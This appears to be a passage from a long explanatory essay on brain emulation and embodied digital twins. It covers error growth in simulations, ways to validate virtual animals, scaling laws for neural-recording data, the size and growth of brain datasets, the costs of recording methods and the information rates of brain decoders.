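Within 10 million steps, the simulated fish was switching between swimming and resting much as real fish do. With four other curiosity-based rewards, it ended up either always swimming or always resting. Keller and colleagues then compared the network with recordings of about 130,000 neurons and 130,000 astrocytes in real fish, and report that it captured nearly all the explainable variance.

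That score is impressive, but it covers only average activity around the moments when fish switched between swimming and giving up. Activity at those moments was almost identical across real fish, so there was essentially one pattern to match. The comparison also paired each recorded cell with whichever artificial unit matched it best, which raises the score. An untrained network and white noise still did much worse, so the procedure wasn't so lenient that anything would pass.

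The fish also didn't learn from the recordings, which the researchers used only as a check. It resembles real fish because of a reward that the researchers designed with this behavior in mind. In *Small Wonder*, a Brown University article by Schrafft, Leo Kozachkov, one of the model's creators, describes it as pursuing its goal "without any previous training". That slightly overstates the case, because the frozen model had already been trained with a reward shaped so that the fish would rest once it had regained its position.

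An artificial animal that learns its goals from recordings and pursues them in a virtual world would be a much larger achievement. In *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an Allen Institute article, Muir (2026) reports that a working software model of a small animal's brain could arrive within several years.

### How errors compound

A small error can matter a lot in a long simulation because every step starts from the result of the last one. Suppose a virtual rat's position is off by *d*ₜ millimeters at step *t*. The next step multiplies the existing error by some factor *a* and adds a new error of 0.1 millimeters:

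*d*ₜ₊₁ = *a* *d*ₜ + 0.1

If *a* is below 1, the rat partly corrects its mistakes, as an animal does when it notices it is drifting toward a wall. If *a* is exactly 1, the mistakes add up. If *a* is above 1, each mistake makes the next one worse. Starting with no error, the rat is off by these distances:

| Factor *a* | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 mm | 1.0 mm | 1.0 mm |
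| 1 | 1.0 mm | 5.0 mm | 10 mm |
| 1.05 | 1.3 mm | 21 mm | 261 mm |

After 10 steps the three rats are within a millimeter of each other, so a short test could easily miss the difference. After 100 steps, one is off by a millimeter and another by more than its own body length. The example keeps the new error fixed at 0.1 millimeters, which is optimistic. The new errors should also grow as the simulated rat drifts into positions that no recorded rat was ever in, because the model has less relevant data there.

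Zhang and colleagues measured something like this. They had the simulated rat follow a long recording that wasn't in its training data and stopped each run when its body strayed too far from the real rat's. About 75 percent of runs were still going after half a minute and 40 percent after two minutes. This is good for a network trained on five-second clips, but if the failure rate between those two points continued, only about 1 run in 70 would last ten minutes. The test was also easier than free behavior, because the network was always given the real rat's next movements, and a model that chooses its own movements wouldn't have them to follow.

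### Judging a virtual animal

Researchers can score an embodied digital twin by starting it in the same state as a real animal and measuring how far apart they are later. The usual measure is root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference, in joint angles or neural activity. Mineault and colleagues think this works only over short periods, because brains and bodies may be chaotic, so that a tiny difference at the start becomes a large one later. If so, even an excellent twin would drift away from the real animal, just as an excellent weather model can't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year.

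A climate model can still say how much rain to expect in a typical year. Mineault and colleagues propose judging long simulations in the same way, by whether they get the "neural climate" right. One way to do this is to compare how often the twin and the animal are in each state, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is the share of time the real animal spends in a state and *q* is the twin's share. Suppose a real mouse rests 50 percent of the time, walks 30 percent and grooms 20 percent, while its twin rests 50 percent, walks 40 percent and grooms 10 percent. The divergence is 0.3 log(0.3/0.4) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.1), or about 0.05, where 0 would be a perfect match. But a twin that switched at random between resting, walking and grooming ten times a second could score 0, so a good test also has to include the order and duration of behaviors.

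The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed a broader check, the embodied Turing test. A virtual animal passes if observers can't tell it from a living one in a virtual environment. A virtual beaver has to behave as beavers generally do, including in environments unlike the ones it trained in, but it doesn't have to match what a particular beaver would do next. Because human observers are slow, researchers might want to replace them with an AI judge. Mineault and colleagues warn that a twin could then get better at satisfying the judge without becoming more like a beaver. They also want tests of whether a twin learns, and whether it struggles with the same things as the real animal.

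The embodied Turing test is a fair standard for a model of a species but a weak one for a copy of an individual, because a virtual mouse could pass without having any of the habits of the mouse it was based on. To show that those habits had carried over, researchers would have to compare the virtual mouse with new recordings of the original mouse and of other mice, and find that it resembled the original more than the others.

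Few existing simulations have been seriously tested on behavior. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), compares 12 landmark simulations and finds that they model connections well but have had "limited behavioral validation". The full report lists three core capabilities that whole brain emulation requires: recording brain activity, mapping brain structure, and emulation and embodiment.

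### Correlations, causes and stimulation

Even a twin that passes all these tests might be wrong about what causes what. When an unrecorded neuron drives two recorded ones, A and B, the model can wrongly represent A as the cause of B. More recordings of the same kind can't fix this, because they would look the same if A did drive B.

This matters even in a simulation that no experimenter interferes with. When the model gets A wrong, it effectively switches A on or off without the hidden neuron. It then changes B too, although B in a real brain would have carried on as before. Mistakes about what causes what can therefore make errors compound faster in a long simulation.

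Mitelut's answer draws on experiments that stimulate the brain directly. During operations on awake patients, electrical stimulation has produced emotions, images, speech and even a desire to act. In mice, researchers have used light to activate neurons in the visual system and cause perceptions that the mice then acted on. Mitelut concludes that behavior and experience depend on which states the brain reaches, not on how it gets there, and calls this the path-independence conjecture. If it is true, an emulator has to produce the right sequence of states but doesn't have to copy how the brain produces them.

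The experiments are weaker support than they first seem, because an electrode only starts the process and the patient's own brain, with its wiring intact, carries it out. Mitelut accepts that the stimulation very likely engages specific circuits. The results suggest that a brain can reach the same state from an artificial starting point, but they don't show that a model trained only on recordings could predict what the electrode would do.

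Stimulation is more useful as a source of training data. If researchers switch A off and B keeps firing, the model can learn that A wasn't causing B to fire. Mineault and colleagues point to work on *C. elegans*, in which scientists have begun stimulating all of the worm's neurons and measuring the effects. The same experiments could also test the model, and *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* calls for judging emulations partly on how they respond to controlled disturbances. This is far harder in larger animals. Researchers could stimulate only a tiny fraction of a mouse's neurons and would have to rely on the model to infer the rest.

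## How accuracy grows with the amount of brain data

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's performance changes as it gets more data, more parameters (adjustable weights) or more computing power. Researchers fit the formula to a series of small training runs and use it to predict how a larger one will turn out. The best-known scaling laws describe language models, whose error falls roughly as

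error = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. If β is 0.35, each doubling of the data shrinks the last term by a little over a fifth. With a similar formula for brain recordings, researchers could estimate whether a low-fidelity emulation needs ten hours of data or ten million hours.

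### A curve for visual neurons

Mineault and colleagues collected results from ten studies of sensory digital twins in mice and macaques, and compared accuracy with recording time. An S-shaped curve fitted the results well in all three brain areas they looked at:

explainable variance explained = σ(*a* log *t* + *c*)

Here *t* is the recording time, *a* sets how steep the curve is, and *c* shifts it left or right. The sigmoid function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, every doubling of *t* adds the same amount to the number inside the brackets. Each doubling raises accuracy most when accuracy is around 50 percent, and less as it nears 100.

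Mineault and colleagues extended the curves in 2024 and projected that twins would reach 80 percent after about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1 (the primary visual cortex), 8 hours in mouse V1, and 26 hours in macaque V4, which processes the signals further. A session with today's best electrode probes lasts at most 3 or 4 hours, so for V4 researchers would need implants that stay in place for days, or a method such as calcium imaging that lets them combine recordings from several days.

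These projections describe a best case, because all but one of the studies used still natural images and tested the models on more images of the same kind. The studies also processed their data in different ways, and some reported only correlations, which Mineault and colleagues squared to get an approximate score. Experimenters might need less recording time if they chose each image based on the neuron's earlier responses, since some images reveal more about a neuron than others.

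The S-shape surprised the team, who then found a simple case in which it follows from the mathematics. Suppose a neuron's response is a weighted sum of *M* features plus noise with variance *v* (where the signal has a variance of 1), and researchers estimate the weights from *N* observations. The share of the signal they can predict is approximately

*N* / (*N* + *Mv*)

With 100 features and a noise variance of 4, the formula gives 50 percent after 400 observations, 67 percent after 800 and 80 percent after 1,600. Twice as many features would require twice as many observations to reach the same percentages. The formula can also be written as σ(log *N* − log *M* − log *v*), which is the same S-shaped curve with a slope of 1.

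### Why a wrong core limits accuracy

A readout can only combine the features that the core computes. For example, some V1 neurons respond to an edge in any of several nearby positions. If the core outputs only the brightness of each pixel, no weighted sum of its features can reproduce that response. More recording brings the readout closer to the best available weights, but it can't remove the error that remains with those weights.

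Mineault and colleagues simulated this by hiding some of the features that drove a neuron. The curve became lower and moved to the right:

explainable variance explained = *R*² × σ(*a* log *t* + *b* log *R*² + *c*)

*R*² is the highest score that any readout could reach with that core. If it is 0.6, the readout can explain at most 60 percent of the explainable variance, however long the recording. Learning is also slower, because the part of the response that the core can't explain acts as extra noise. The simpler formula has no such limit, so the projections of 3, 8 and 26 hours assume that the core is good enough to allow 80 percent.

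More data can also improve the core itself. Using measurements from mouse V1 that Lurz and colleagues published in 2021, Mineault and colleagues fitted a second curve for the ceiling:

*R*² = σ(*a*_core log(*t* × number of neurons) + *c*_core)

This curve measures data in neuron-hours. The fitted slope was 1.13 for the readout and only 0.15 for the core.

What a doubling buys depends on the base of the logarithm, which the roadmap doesn't state. However, its derivation of the S-shape works only with natural logarithms, and predicts a slope of 1, close to the fitted 1.13. If the base is natural, doubling the data adds 1.13 × 0.693, or 0.78, to the number inside the readout's sigmoid, and 0.15 × 0.693, or 0.10, to the number inside the core's. (With base-10 logarithms, the additions would be less than half as large.) The effect on the score depends on where it starts:

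| Before doubling | Readout's score, as a share of the ceiling, after doubling recording time | Core's ceiling after doubling neuron-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 22% |
| 50% | 69% | 53% |
| 80% | 90% | 82% |

To go from 50 to 80 percent, the readout needs 3.4 times as much data and the core about 10,000 times as much. The second figure extrapolates one study's curve far beyond its data, so it is only a rough indication of how slowly cores improve. But a core's neuron-hours can come from any number of animals, as they did for Wang and colleagues' shared core. Mineault and colleagues tentatively conclude that two or three hours of data from a new animal should be enough for good models of its visual neurons, if the core has already been trained on data from many others.

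### More data or a larger model?

Two newer projects had enough data to test whether brain models are limited by their size or by a shortage of data. Willeke and colleagues trained OmniMouse on about 150 billion readings of neural activity from 2.3 million neurons in 73 mice. They first used all 323 recording sessions and varied the shared network from 1 million to 300 million parameters. Accuracy rose up to 80 million parameters and barely changed after that. When forecasting from past activity alone, the smallest network scored 0.18 and the two largest reached the top score of 0.25.

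Willeke and colleagues then varied the number of sessions from 8 to 323, using networks of 5, 20 and 80 million parameters. The test recordings always came from the same seven mice, which were in every training set. More sessions improved accuracy at every network size and helped the larger networks most. They conclude that a lack of data now limits these models, whereas progress in language models, which have enormous datasets, has come mainly from adding parameters.

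However, the gains from more data can be small. When the 5-million-parameter network was trained on forty times as many sessions, its forecast scores rose only from 0.18 to 0.22, or from 0.25 to 0.32 when it was also given the film. That is about 0.01 per doubling of the data. The extra sessions contained other neurons, so they could help mainly by improving the shared network, and the small gains are consistent with the shallow slope that Mineault and colleagues found for cores. The scores aren't adjusted for noise, so it isn't clear how much further they could rise.

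Decoding behavior from neural activity improved more. The correlation between predicted and actual running speed rose from 0.44 to 0.57 when the same small network was trained on all the sessions, and reached 0.75 with a larger network of 80 million parameters. But the only behaviors in the data were running and changes in the eyes.

Han, Gwon and colleagues (2025), in *DIVER-1*, ran similar experiments on 5,310 hours of recordings from 37 people with electrodes on or inside the brain. Each electrode picked up the combined voltage of many neurons. The researchers trained the model to fill in hidden parts of the signal, then tested how well they could tell from its internal activity, for example, whether someone watching a film was hearing speech.

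Han and colleagues varied the share of the data used from 1 to 100 percent, the size of the model from 13 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the number of passes through the data from 1 to 64. More data gave the most reliable improvement. More passes also helped, while more parameters had weak and mixed effects on the decoding tests. The largest models did worse than smaller ones when training was brief. Han and colleagues recommend collecting new recordings first, then training for longer, and enlarging the model last.

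Repeating old data is a partial substitute for collecting more. In the law that Han and colleagues fitted, *U* hours of recordings plus *R* repetitions are worth

*U* × [1 + *R** × (1 − *e*^(−*R*/*R**))]

hours of fresh data, where *R** measures how long repetition stays useful. It came out at 9.5 for their main version, so eight passes are worth about six passes' worth of new recordings, and no number of passes can be worth more than 10.5. In practice, decoding became slightly worse between 32 and 64 passes. The exponent for data, β, was 0.35, close to the 0.37 that other researchers found for language models. A version that divided the signal more finely gave only 0.12, but Han and colleagues consider that fit less reliable.

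The source of the data also mattered. The speech test used recordings of children watching films. A model pretrained on recordings from the same collection scored 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One pretrained on an equal amount of data from adults in another country scored 0.71. With 16 times as much adult data, the score rose to 0.84, higher than with the children's recordings, but 63 times as much raised it only to 0.85.

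### Diminishing returns

Chen, Wang and Yue (2026), in *iBrain*, found a similar slowdown. They pretrained a model on 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 7,160 hours of recordings, which included both intracranial voltages and the spikes of individual neurons. After each run, they fine-tuned the model to decode movement from neural activity. Between the smallest and largest amounts of data, the share of variance it explained rose from 0.882 to 0.914 on a test using the motor cortex of macaques reaching for targets, and from 0.887 to 0.903 on another test. The gains became smaller beyond 2,000 hours.

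Scores near 0.9 leave little room to improve, which could be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues suspect that the recordings are repetitive. Another hour from the same person on the same day may add very little new information, so the variety of the data grows more slowly than the number of hours.

They also varied the amount of data from the decoding task itself. Going from a tenth of the labeled trials to all of them raised the score from 0.817 to 0.914 on the first test and from 0.588 to 0.903 on the second. These gains were about 3 and 20 times as large, respectively, as those from fourteen times more pretraining. For modeling a particular behavior, recording more of that behavior may therefore be a better use of time than adding to a general collection.

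### More people or more hours per person?

If recordings from one person are repetitive, recording more people should help. Han and colleagues tested this by keeping the total amount of data fixed and spreading it over 2 to 16 people. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with the number of people, and they suggest there is a best balance between variety and the amount of data from each person. They trained with only two passes through the data, so the balance might shift with longer training.

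Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding*, studied the question in more detail. They trained five kinds of network on four public datasets of scalp recordings. Two involved telling normal recordings from abnormal ones, one involved identifying movements that people imagined, and one involved identifying stages of sleep. They varied both the number of people and the number of short recordings, or trials, from each person, and always tested on people the network had never seen. They then fitted the formula

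error = *A* × (trials per person)^(−α) + *B* × (number of people)^(−β) + *L*

where *L* is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and both quantities are relative to their median in the experiments.

Adding people helped more than adding trials for the two datasets of normal and abnormal recordings. For sleep, most networks gained more from additional trials, and for imagined movement neither clearly helped more. Once there were enough people, recording each one for longer helped little. About two minutes per person was enough for imagined movement, four minutes for one of the abnormality datasets, and a single night for sleep.

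Using one of the networks, Mauricio and colleagues also compared different ways of splitting the same total amount of data between people and trials per person. The split usually made little difference. The main exception was with a small amount of imagined-movement data, where 5 people with 72 trials each gave worse results than 12 people with 30 each. They advise recruiting more people first. The earlier studies they review had conflicting results. One on EEG also favored more participants, while one on decoding images from brain signals suggested that the amount of data per person may matter more.

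The fitted formulas were useful for short extrapolations. Mauricio and colleagues fitted them to data from up to half of the available people, and in most cases the formulas closely predicted the error with 75 or 100 percent of them. Longer extrapolations would be risky because *L* came out as zero in 11 of the 20 fits, which would mean that a network with unlimited data makes no errors. That is very unlikely for signals as noisy as EEG.

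The advice to favor more people also depends on what the model is for. A network meant to work on people it wasn't trained on needs to learn what people have in common, so testing it on new people favors training data from many people. A copy of one person also has to capture how that person differs from everyone else, which other people's recordings can't supply. A shared core, like those in the mouse models, would be a compromise, because only the readout would have to be fitted to data from the person being copied.

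### How complex is a whole brain's activity?

The amount of data needed to model a whole brain depends partly on the dimensionality of its activity, which is the number of independent patterns needed to describe what its neurons do. If the activity of a thousand neurons always rose and fell together, one pattern would describe them all, and recording a single neuron would be as informative as recording every one.

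Mineault and colleagues estimated the number of shared patterns of neural activity in three animals. They split the recorded neurons into two groups, looked for patterns that the groups shared, and counted those that reappeared in parts of the recording they had set aside. They found about 30 patterns in the worm *C. elegans*, which is a tenth of its number of neurons, and hundreds in larval zebrafish, which is less than a thousandth of theirs. For mice, they extrapolated to between 10,000 and 1 million. Even the highest figure is far below the number of neurons in a mouse's brain, which suggests that low-fidelity emulation doesn't require recording every neuron.

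The range for mice is very wide, however. In the simple formula above, the data needed grows in proportion to the number of features, so a hundredfold uncertainty about the number of patterns makes the amount of data equally uncertain. Mineault and colleagues suspect that the low and high estimates differ because one came from spontaneous activity and the other partly from responses to images. The count also kept growing as they included more neurons, by about 40 to 90 percent with each doubling, depending on the dataset. A recording can reveal only the patterns that the animal's situation brings out, so a mouse watching a screen probably shows only some of the patterns its brain can produce.

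Han and colleagues mention another approach, based on theoretical work that links the data exponent β to the dimensionality *d* of the signal, roughly as β = 2/*d*. Their two fits would put *d* at about 6 and 16 for the same recordings, so this approach doesn't yet settle the question.

### From predicting neurons to thinking

These curves can't be extended to estimate how much brain data a model would need to reach human-level thought. The scores measure how well a model predicts neural activity, or how well it decodes simple facts such as a sleep stage or the direction of an arm movement. None of these studies measures reasoning, planning or moral judgment, and apparently nobody has fitted a curve for how those improve with the amount of brain data. A model that predicts 80 percent of the explainable variance in V1 is a good model of how V1 responds to images, but it might be no use for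 predicting how an animal makes decisions.

Even the curves for neurons don't carry over well from one brain area to another. The projection for macaque V4 is about nine times the one for V1, although both areas process vision. Mineault and colleagues expect higher areas to need more elaborate cores and to depend more on the brain's internal state. The jump from V4 to areas involved in planning could be much larger, but the visual data don't indicate how large.

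*Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) tested whether fMRI data could help a language model predict recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface. Predictions improved with the logarithm of the number of stories in the fMRI data, so each doubling produced roughly the same gain. The gains were largest in areas where the model already predicted well, so more fMRI data may do more to refine what a language model already captures than to add what it misses.

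A scaling law for thinking would have to link the amount of brain data to performance on a task. *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* (2026) derives a law of this kind for a simplified mathematical model in which a network learns from both brain recordings and task examples. It includes a formula for how many task examples a given amount of brain data can replace. The result depends on how noisy the recordings are, how many dimensions the activity has, and how closely the recorded activity relates to the task. Nobody knows how closely recorded activity relates to a task like weighing a moral dilemma, so the formula can't yet give a number for such tasks.

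Willeke and colleagues hope that larger and richer datasets will lead to sudden new abilities, as in language models, where small improvements in prediction sometimes came with skills that smaller models lacked. But language models learned from text in which people explain, argue and solve problems, so better prediction required them to pick up some of those skills. Predicting activity in a mouse's visual cortex during a film doesn't require anything comparable. To get a similar effect from human brain data, researchers would probably have to record people while they reason and make difficult choices, but most of the human recordings behind these curves come from people watching films, sleeping or staying in hospital.

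## What brain data costs and how much it tells per hour

Neuroscientists share many of their recordings in public archives, where anyone can use them to train a model. In 2024, Mineault and colleagues counted around 100,000 hours of recordings in the main archives and several large individual datasets. The most common kind came from people with epilepsy. Doctors implant electrodes in these patients' brains and often record continuously for a week.

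The single-neuron recordings from animals totaled about 3.3 million neuron-hours. On DANDI, one of the archives, the ten largest datasets supplied more than 94 percent of the neuron-hours. Most of these datasets were from mice and zebrafish, and one was from macaques.

Recording all 86 billion neurons in a human brain for one hour would yield 86 billion neuron-hours, about 26,000 times the total in the inventory. The archives therefore hold the equivalent of about a seventh of a second of one human brain's activity. This comparison makes the shortage look worse than it is, since a model may not need every neuron. But 100,000 hours is also modest by machine learning standards. Schons points out that training Whisper, a program that transcribes speech, took 680,000 hours of audio. All of that audio came with matching text, whereas the archives mix many species, recording methods and tasks.

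### Newer and private collections

Single projects now approach the size of the whole 2024 inventory. The recordings in BrainWideBench total about a quarter of the inventory's neuron-hours, though the two may overlap. OmniMouse used 2.3 million neurons, so if its mice were imaged for an hour and a half on average, it had more neuron-hours than all the archives combined.

Human datasets are growing too. *LibriBrain* contains more than 50 hours of recordings from one person listening to nearly all of the Sherlock Holmes stories. It used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Decoders, programs that infer from brain activity what someone is hearing, saying or trying to do, improved substantially with more of this person's data.

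Several experts consulted for *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) assumed that less than 5 percent of existing brain data is public. This is an informal guess, but academic papers often describe their raw data as "available upon request", and companies have little reason to share theirs.

The startup Conduit has one of the largest private collections of brain recordings. Tom's Hardware reports that the company recorded about 10,000 hours in six months in a San Francisco basement, using helmets that require no surgery. Participants sit in booths for two hours and chat with a language model by speaking or typing. Conduit wants to decode what they mean in the seconds before they say it, and believes it has the largest dataset that pairs brain activity with language. The recordings come from thousands of people, so the average participant contributed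 five hours at most, which is very little for copying any one of them.

Neuralink may have even more data from individual neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, three people had used its N1 implant for a total of more than 4,900 hours. At 300 to 1,200 neurons per implant, that would be 1.5 million to 5.9 million neuron-hours, about as much as the animal recordings in the public inventory. It isn't clear how much of this data the company has kept. The data is also probably far more repetitive than the animal data, because it comes from the same three small patches of brain day after day.

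### How fast recordings are growing

Mineault and colleagues estimated how quickly recording technology is improving by using a language model to find papers and combining the results with earlier databases. Since 1990, the number of neurons that scientists can record at once has doubled every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. If these trends continue, electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons will be common in 2035, and imaging will reach 10 million neurons.

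Zanichelli and colleagues later estimated a doubling time of roughly five years for all methods together, with growth accelerating rapidly since optical methods became common. They also multiplied the number of neurons by the number of useful readings per second and found that the product had grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years.

Schons's essay *Building Brains on a Computer* says that scientists in the 1980s could take about 1,000 readings a second in total, from five cells, and that they can now record a million cells 20 times a second. It says data rates have risen 1,000-fold, but these figures imply a 20,000-fold increase. The lower number would be right if the largest recordings run at about one frame a second, the speed Zanichelli and colleagues give for them. Recording a whole human brain 200 times a second would require 17.2 trillion readings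 a second, about 860,000 times the 20 million implied by the essay's figures for current recordings.

Trends in the number of neurons recorded can be misleading. If the number that scientists can image keeps growing at the same rate, they would get from a million mouse neurons to all 70 million in about ten years. But Schons expects that recording a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever. Brain tissue scatters light, so even the best microscopes can image only 1 to 1.3 millimeters deep. Most of them also scan a laser from point to point, so recording more neurons leaves less time for each one and makes the recording either noisier or slower. A stronger laser would help, but it would also heat and damage the tissue. Mineault and colleagues' trend is based on the number of neurons and doesn't account for signal quality.

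The outlook is much worse for humans, because researchers can't use calcium imaging in people. Going from an implant that records 1,000 neurons to recording all 86 billion would take 26 doublings, or about 137 years at the doubling rate for electrodes. Even that estimate is too optimistic, since so many implants would destroy the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues consider complete single-neuron recordings of a human brain "permanently out of reach". A low-fidelity emulation of a person will therefore have to use coarse recordings of the whole brain, detailed recordings of small parts of it, or both.

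### What an hour costs

Zanichelli and colleagues collected prices for the main recording methods, and estimated some themselves:

| Method | Equipment | Running costs | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG (people) | $20,000 to $200,000 | $50 to $200 an hour | Each signal sums millions of neurons, and a blink can be 10 to 100 times stronger than the brain's signal |
| fMRI (people) | Over $10 million for a top scanner | About $1,000 an hour | The blood response takes about 10 seconds to rise and fall, and the person has to lie still |
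| Electrode arrays (animals) | $50,000 to over $250,000 | $500 to $2,000 per array, plus $1,000 to $3,000 for surgery | Only neurons near the implant, and the signal can get worse as the tissue reacts |
| Calcium imaging (animals) | Over $500,000 | $20 to $100 an hour | Shallow, and the light gradually fades the indicator and can harm the cells |

Calcium imaging has a low hourly price, but that price leaves out most of the work. Before the first recording, researchers have to inject a virus carrying the gene for the calcium indicator, wait up to several weeks for the neurons to produce the indicator, and implant a window in the skull. They can instead breed animals that already have the gene, but developing a new line can take years. Schons puts the cost of an hour of neural activity at thousands to tens of thousands of dollars, most of it for equipment and for research and development.

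Recordings from inside the human brain don't have a normal hourly price, because researchers usually depend on patients who need brain surgery anyway or on volunteers in clinical trials of implants. One team used Neuropixels, thin silicon probes with hundreds of recording sites, to record 596 neurons during operations on eight patients, for 10 to 20 minutes at a time. That comes to 100 to 200 neuron-hours, compared with about 150,000 for the MICrONS recordings of a single mouse.

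The cost of fMRI per person depends mainly on time in the scanner. Public datasets usually have 10 to 20 hours per person at most, in sessions of about an hour. The most intensive reach 200 hours, which would cost about $200,000 per person at $1,000 per hour of scanner time. In the Courtois Neuromod project, participants watched six seasons of *Friends*, or about 50 hours, which would cost about $50,000 each.

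Mineault and colleagues recommend this intensive approach for improving AI models. Because the recordings are noisy, it takes tens of hours of data, and ideally hundreds, to work out how one person's brain activity relates to that of an artificial network. Large health surveys such as UK Biobank are much less suitable because they scan many people briefly.

At $1,000 an hour, the 452 hours of scans used to train TRIBE v2 would have cost about $450,000. If Conduit's helmets are as cheap to run as ordinary EEG, its 10,000 hours cost between $500,000 and $2 million. A well-funded AI company could afford many times more, but it might get better results by spending the money on something else.

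### Bits per second

An hour of detailed fMRI can produce about 58 gigabytes of raw images. Most of this is noise or repetition, so file size is a poor measure of a recording's usefulness. A better measure is how quickly a decoder can extract information from it, counted in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose a decoder chooses among *N* equally likely options and is right with probability *P*. If its errors are spread evenly over the other options, each choice provides

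log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂[(1 − *P*) / (*N* − 1)]

bits. The first term is the information in a perfect choice. The other two are negative and correct for mistakes.

The recordings published for *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* come from a man who could no longer speak clearly because of ALS. His implant records brain activity as he tries to talk, and a computer says the words aloud. After further training, the system was 97.5 percent accurate with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and he used it for more than 248 hours of conversation at about 32 words a minute. A perfect choice among 125,000 words provides 16.9 bits, and errors reduce this to 16.3 bits per word, or 8.7 bits a second at that speed.

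Mineault and colleagues compare brain recordings with two estimates for behavior. Speech conveys about 39 bits a second in a wide range of languages, while another estimate puts the limit for many kinds of behavior at about 10. The two are hard to reconcile, since speech is a kind of behavior. Part of the reason may be that they make different assumptions about how predictable people's words and actions are. Mineault and colleagues use the lower figure as their standard, and these are some of the best rates they found for humans:

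| Method | What the decoder recovered | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in or on the brain | Speech | 8.7 and 13.3 |
| Electrodes in the brain | Cursor movements | 8.0 |
| Electrodes in the brain | Handwriting | 6.6 |
| fMRI | Text | 7.0 |
| fMRI | Which image a person saw | 3.2 |
| EEG | Spelling with flickering keys | 16.9 |
| EEG | Ordinary spelling | 1.3 |
| MEG with newer sensors | Spelling | 1.3 |
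| Functional ultrasound | Intended movements | 0.09 |

The highest rate, for EEG, is misleading because it comes from people typing by looking at on-screen keys that each flicker at a different speed. Looking at a key produces a matching rhythm in the visual parts of the brain, so the recording shows which key the person looked at but very little about what they were thinking. A cheap eye tracker could also identify the key. Without the flicker, the rate falls to 1.3 bits a second.

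That leaves only electrodes and fMRI near the standard of 10 bits a second. Neuralink's reported record for cursor control, up to 8.0 bits a second, is no higher than the figure in the table. A thin sheet of tiny electrodes on the brain's surface has reached 45 bits a second for images, but researchers had not tried it in humans when Mineault and colleagues wrote.

Functional ultrasound, which tracks blood flow with sound waves, could improve a lot. Its very low score is based on a tiny volume of brain, and in theory the method could cover thousands of times more. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a probe that can reportedly image over 30 percent of the human brain. But functional ultrasound works best through an opening or a special window in the skull, and the blood flow it tracks lags neural activity by about a second.

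### Bits per dollar

To compare the value of an hour in the scanner with an hour of written answers, suppose a participant earns $20 an hour for answering difficult questions, and spends half the time thinking and half typing at 30 words a minute. The participant would write 900 words in an hour. At 16.9 bits per word, the figure used in the calculation for the speech implant, that is about 15,200 bits, or 760 per dollar.

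An hour of fMRI, decoded at 7 bits a second, provides about 25,000 bits. That is more than the written answers provide, but the hour costs $1,000, so each dollar buys only 25 bits. The written answers are about 30 times cheaper per bit. To match that price per bit, scanning would have to cost about $33 an hour, or decoders would have to extract around 210 bits a second, more than five times the information rate of speech.

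Ordinary EEG yields between 24 and 94 bits per dollar, which is about the same as fMRI or somewhat better. It is much cheaper than fMRI but yields only 1.3 bits a second, or about 4,700 bits an hour.

These figures depend on rough assumptions. The formula treats all 125,000 words as equally likely, which gives about 17 bits per word. English is predictable, though, and common estimates are closer to 6 bits for a typical word. That would lower the figure for writing to about 270 bits per dollar. The fMRI figure for text would probably fall too, so the gap might not change much. Even if the fMRI figure stayed the same, writing would still be about ten times cheaper per bit than scanning.

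The $200,000 that pays for 200 hours of scanning could instead pay one person to write for 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work. For a model meant to imitate a person's opinions, the scans seem unlikely to be more useful than the writing.

### When brain data would still be worth buying

Mineault and colleagues think researchers should not collect brain data on this scale until they find a use for which it beats behavioral data. They describe two situations in which it might. In one, brain data becomes competitive in bits per dollar, which would require both a high information rate and a low cost per additional hour. They doubt that fMRI can become competitive, because it needs special rooms, technicians and coolant for the magnets. Their candidates are electrodes in the brain, electrodes on its surface, and functional ultrasound. All three normally involve surgery, so the cost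 per hour could be low only if people kept their implants for years and recorded themselves in daily life, as Neuralink's participants could.

In the other situation, behavior doesn't reveal the information at all. A driver who brakes in time to avoid an accident may be unable to explain what alerted them to the danger. Someone may praise a friend's terrible novel, and the words alone won't show whether the praise is sincere. Mineault and colleagues also list moral judgments, complex emotions, and the steps people take when they reason or plan. For these, the price per bit matters less because there is no cheaper source.

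Some evidence suggests that brain recordings contain things people haven't said. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* describes using implanted electrodes to decode words that people only imagined saying. The researchers could also detect some inner speech they hadn't asked for, while participants counted or recalled a sequence. They were concerned enough to develop ways to stop an implant from decoding private thoughts by accident.

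Decoding silent counting is still far from decoding a moral judgment. The participants could easily have said the numbers aloud, so the implant revealed nothing that researchers couldn't have learned by asking. Conduit's plan has a similar problem, because its participants say or type what they mean a few seconds later. To meet the second condition, researchers would have to find something that people can't or won't report, and then show that they had decoded it correctly. Showing this is especially difficult, because the usual way to check a decoder is to ask the person.

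Mineault and colleagues suggest recording people for ten hours or more each while they play games that involve cooperation and guessing what others think. One of their examples is Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. A player's messages show what they promised, and their next move shows whether they kept the promise. A recording could be valuable if it showed when the player decided to break the promise, and the move would provide at least a partial check.

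A decoding rate is also only a minimum for the information in a recording, because a decoder extracts only what it was trained to recover. A decoder trained to recover words won't extract signs of boredom or disgust, but a model trained to predict the whole recording might learn from them.

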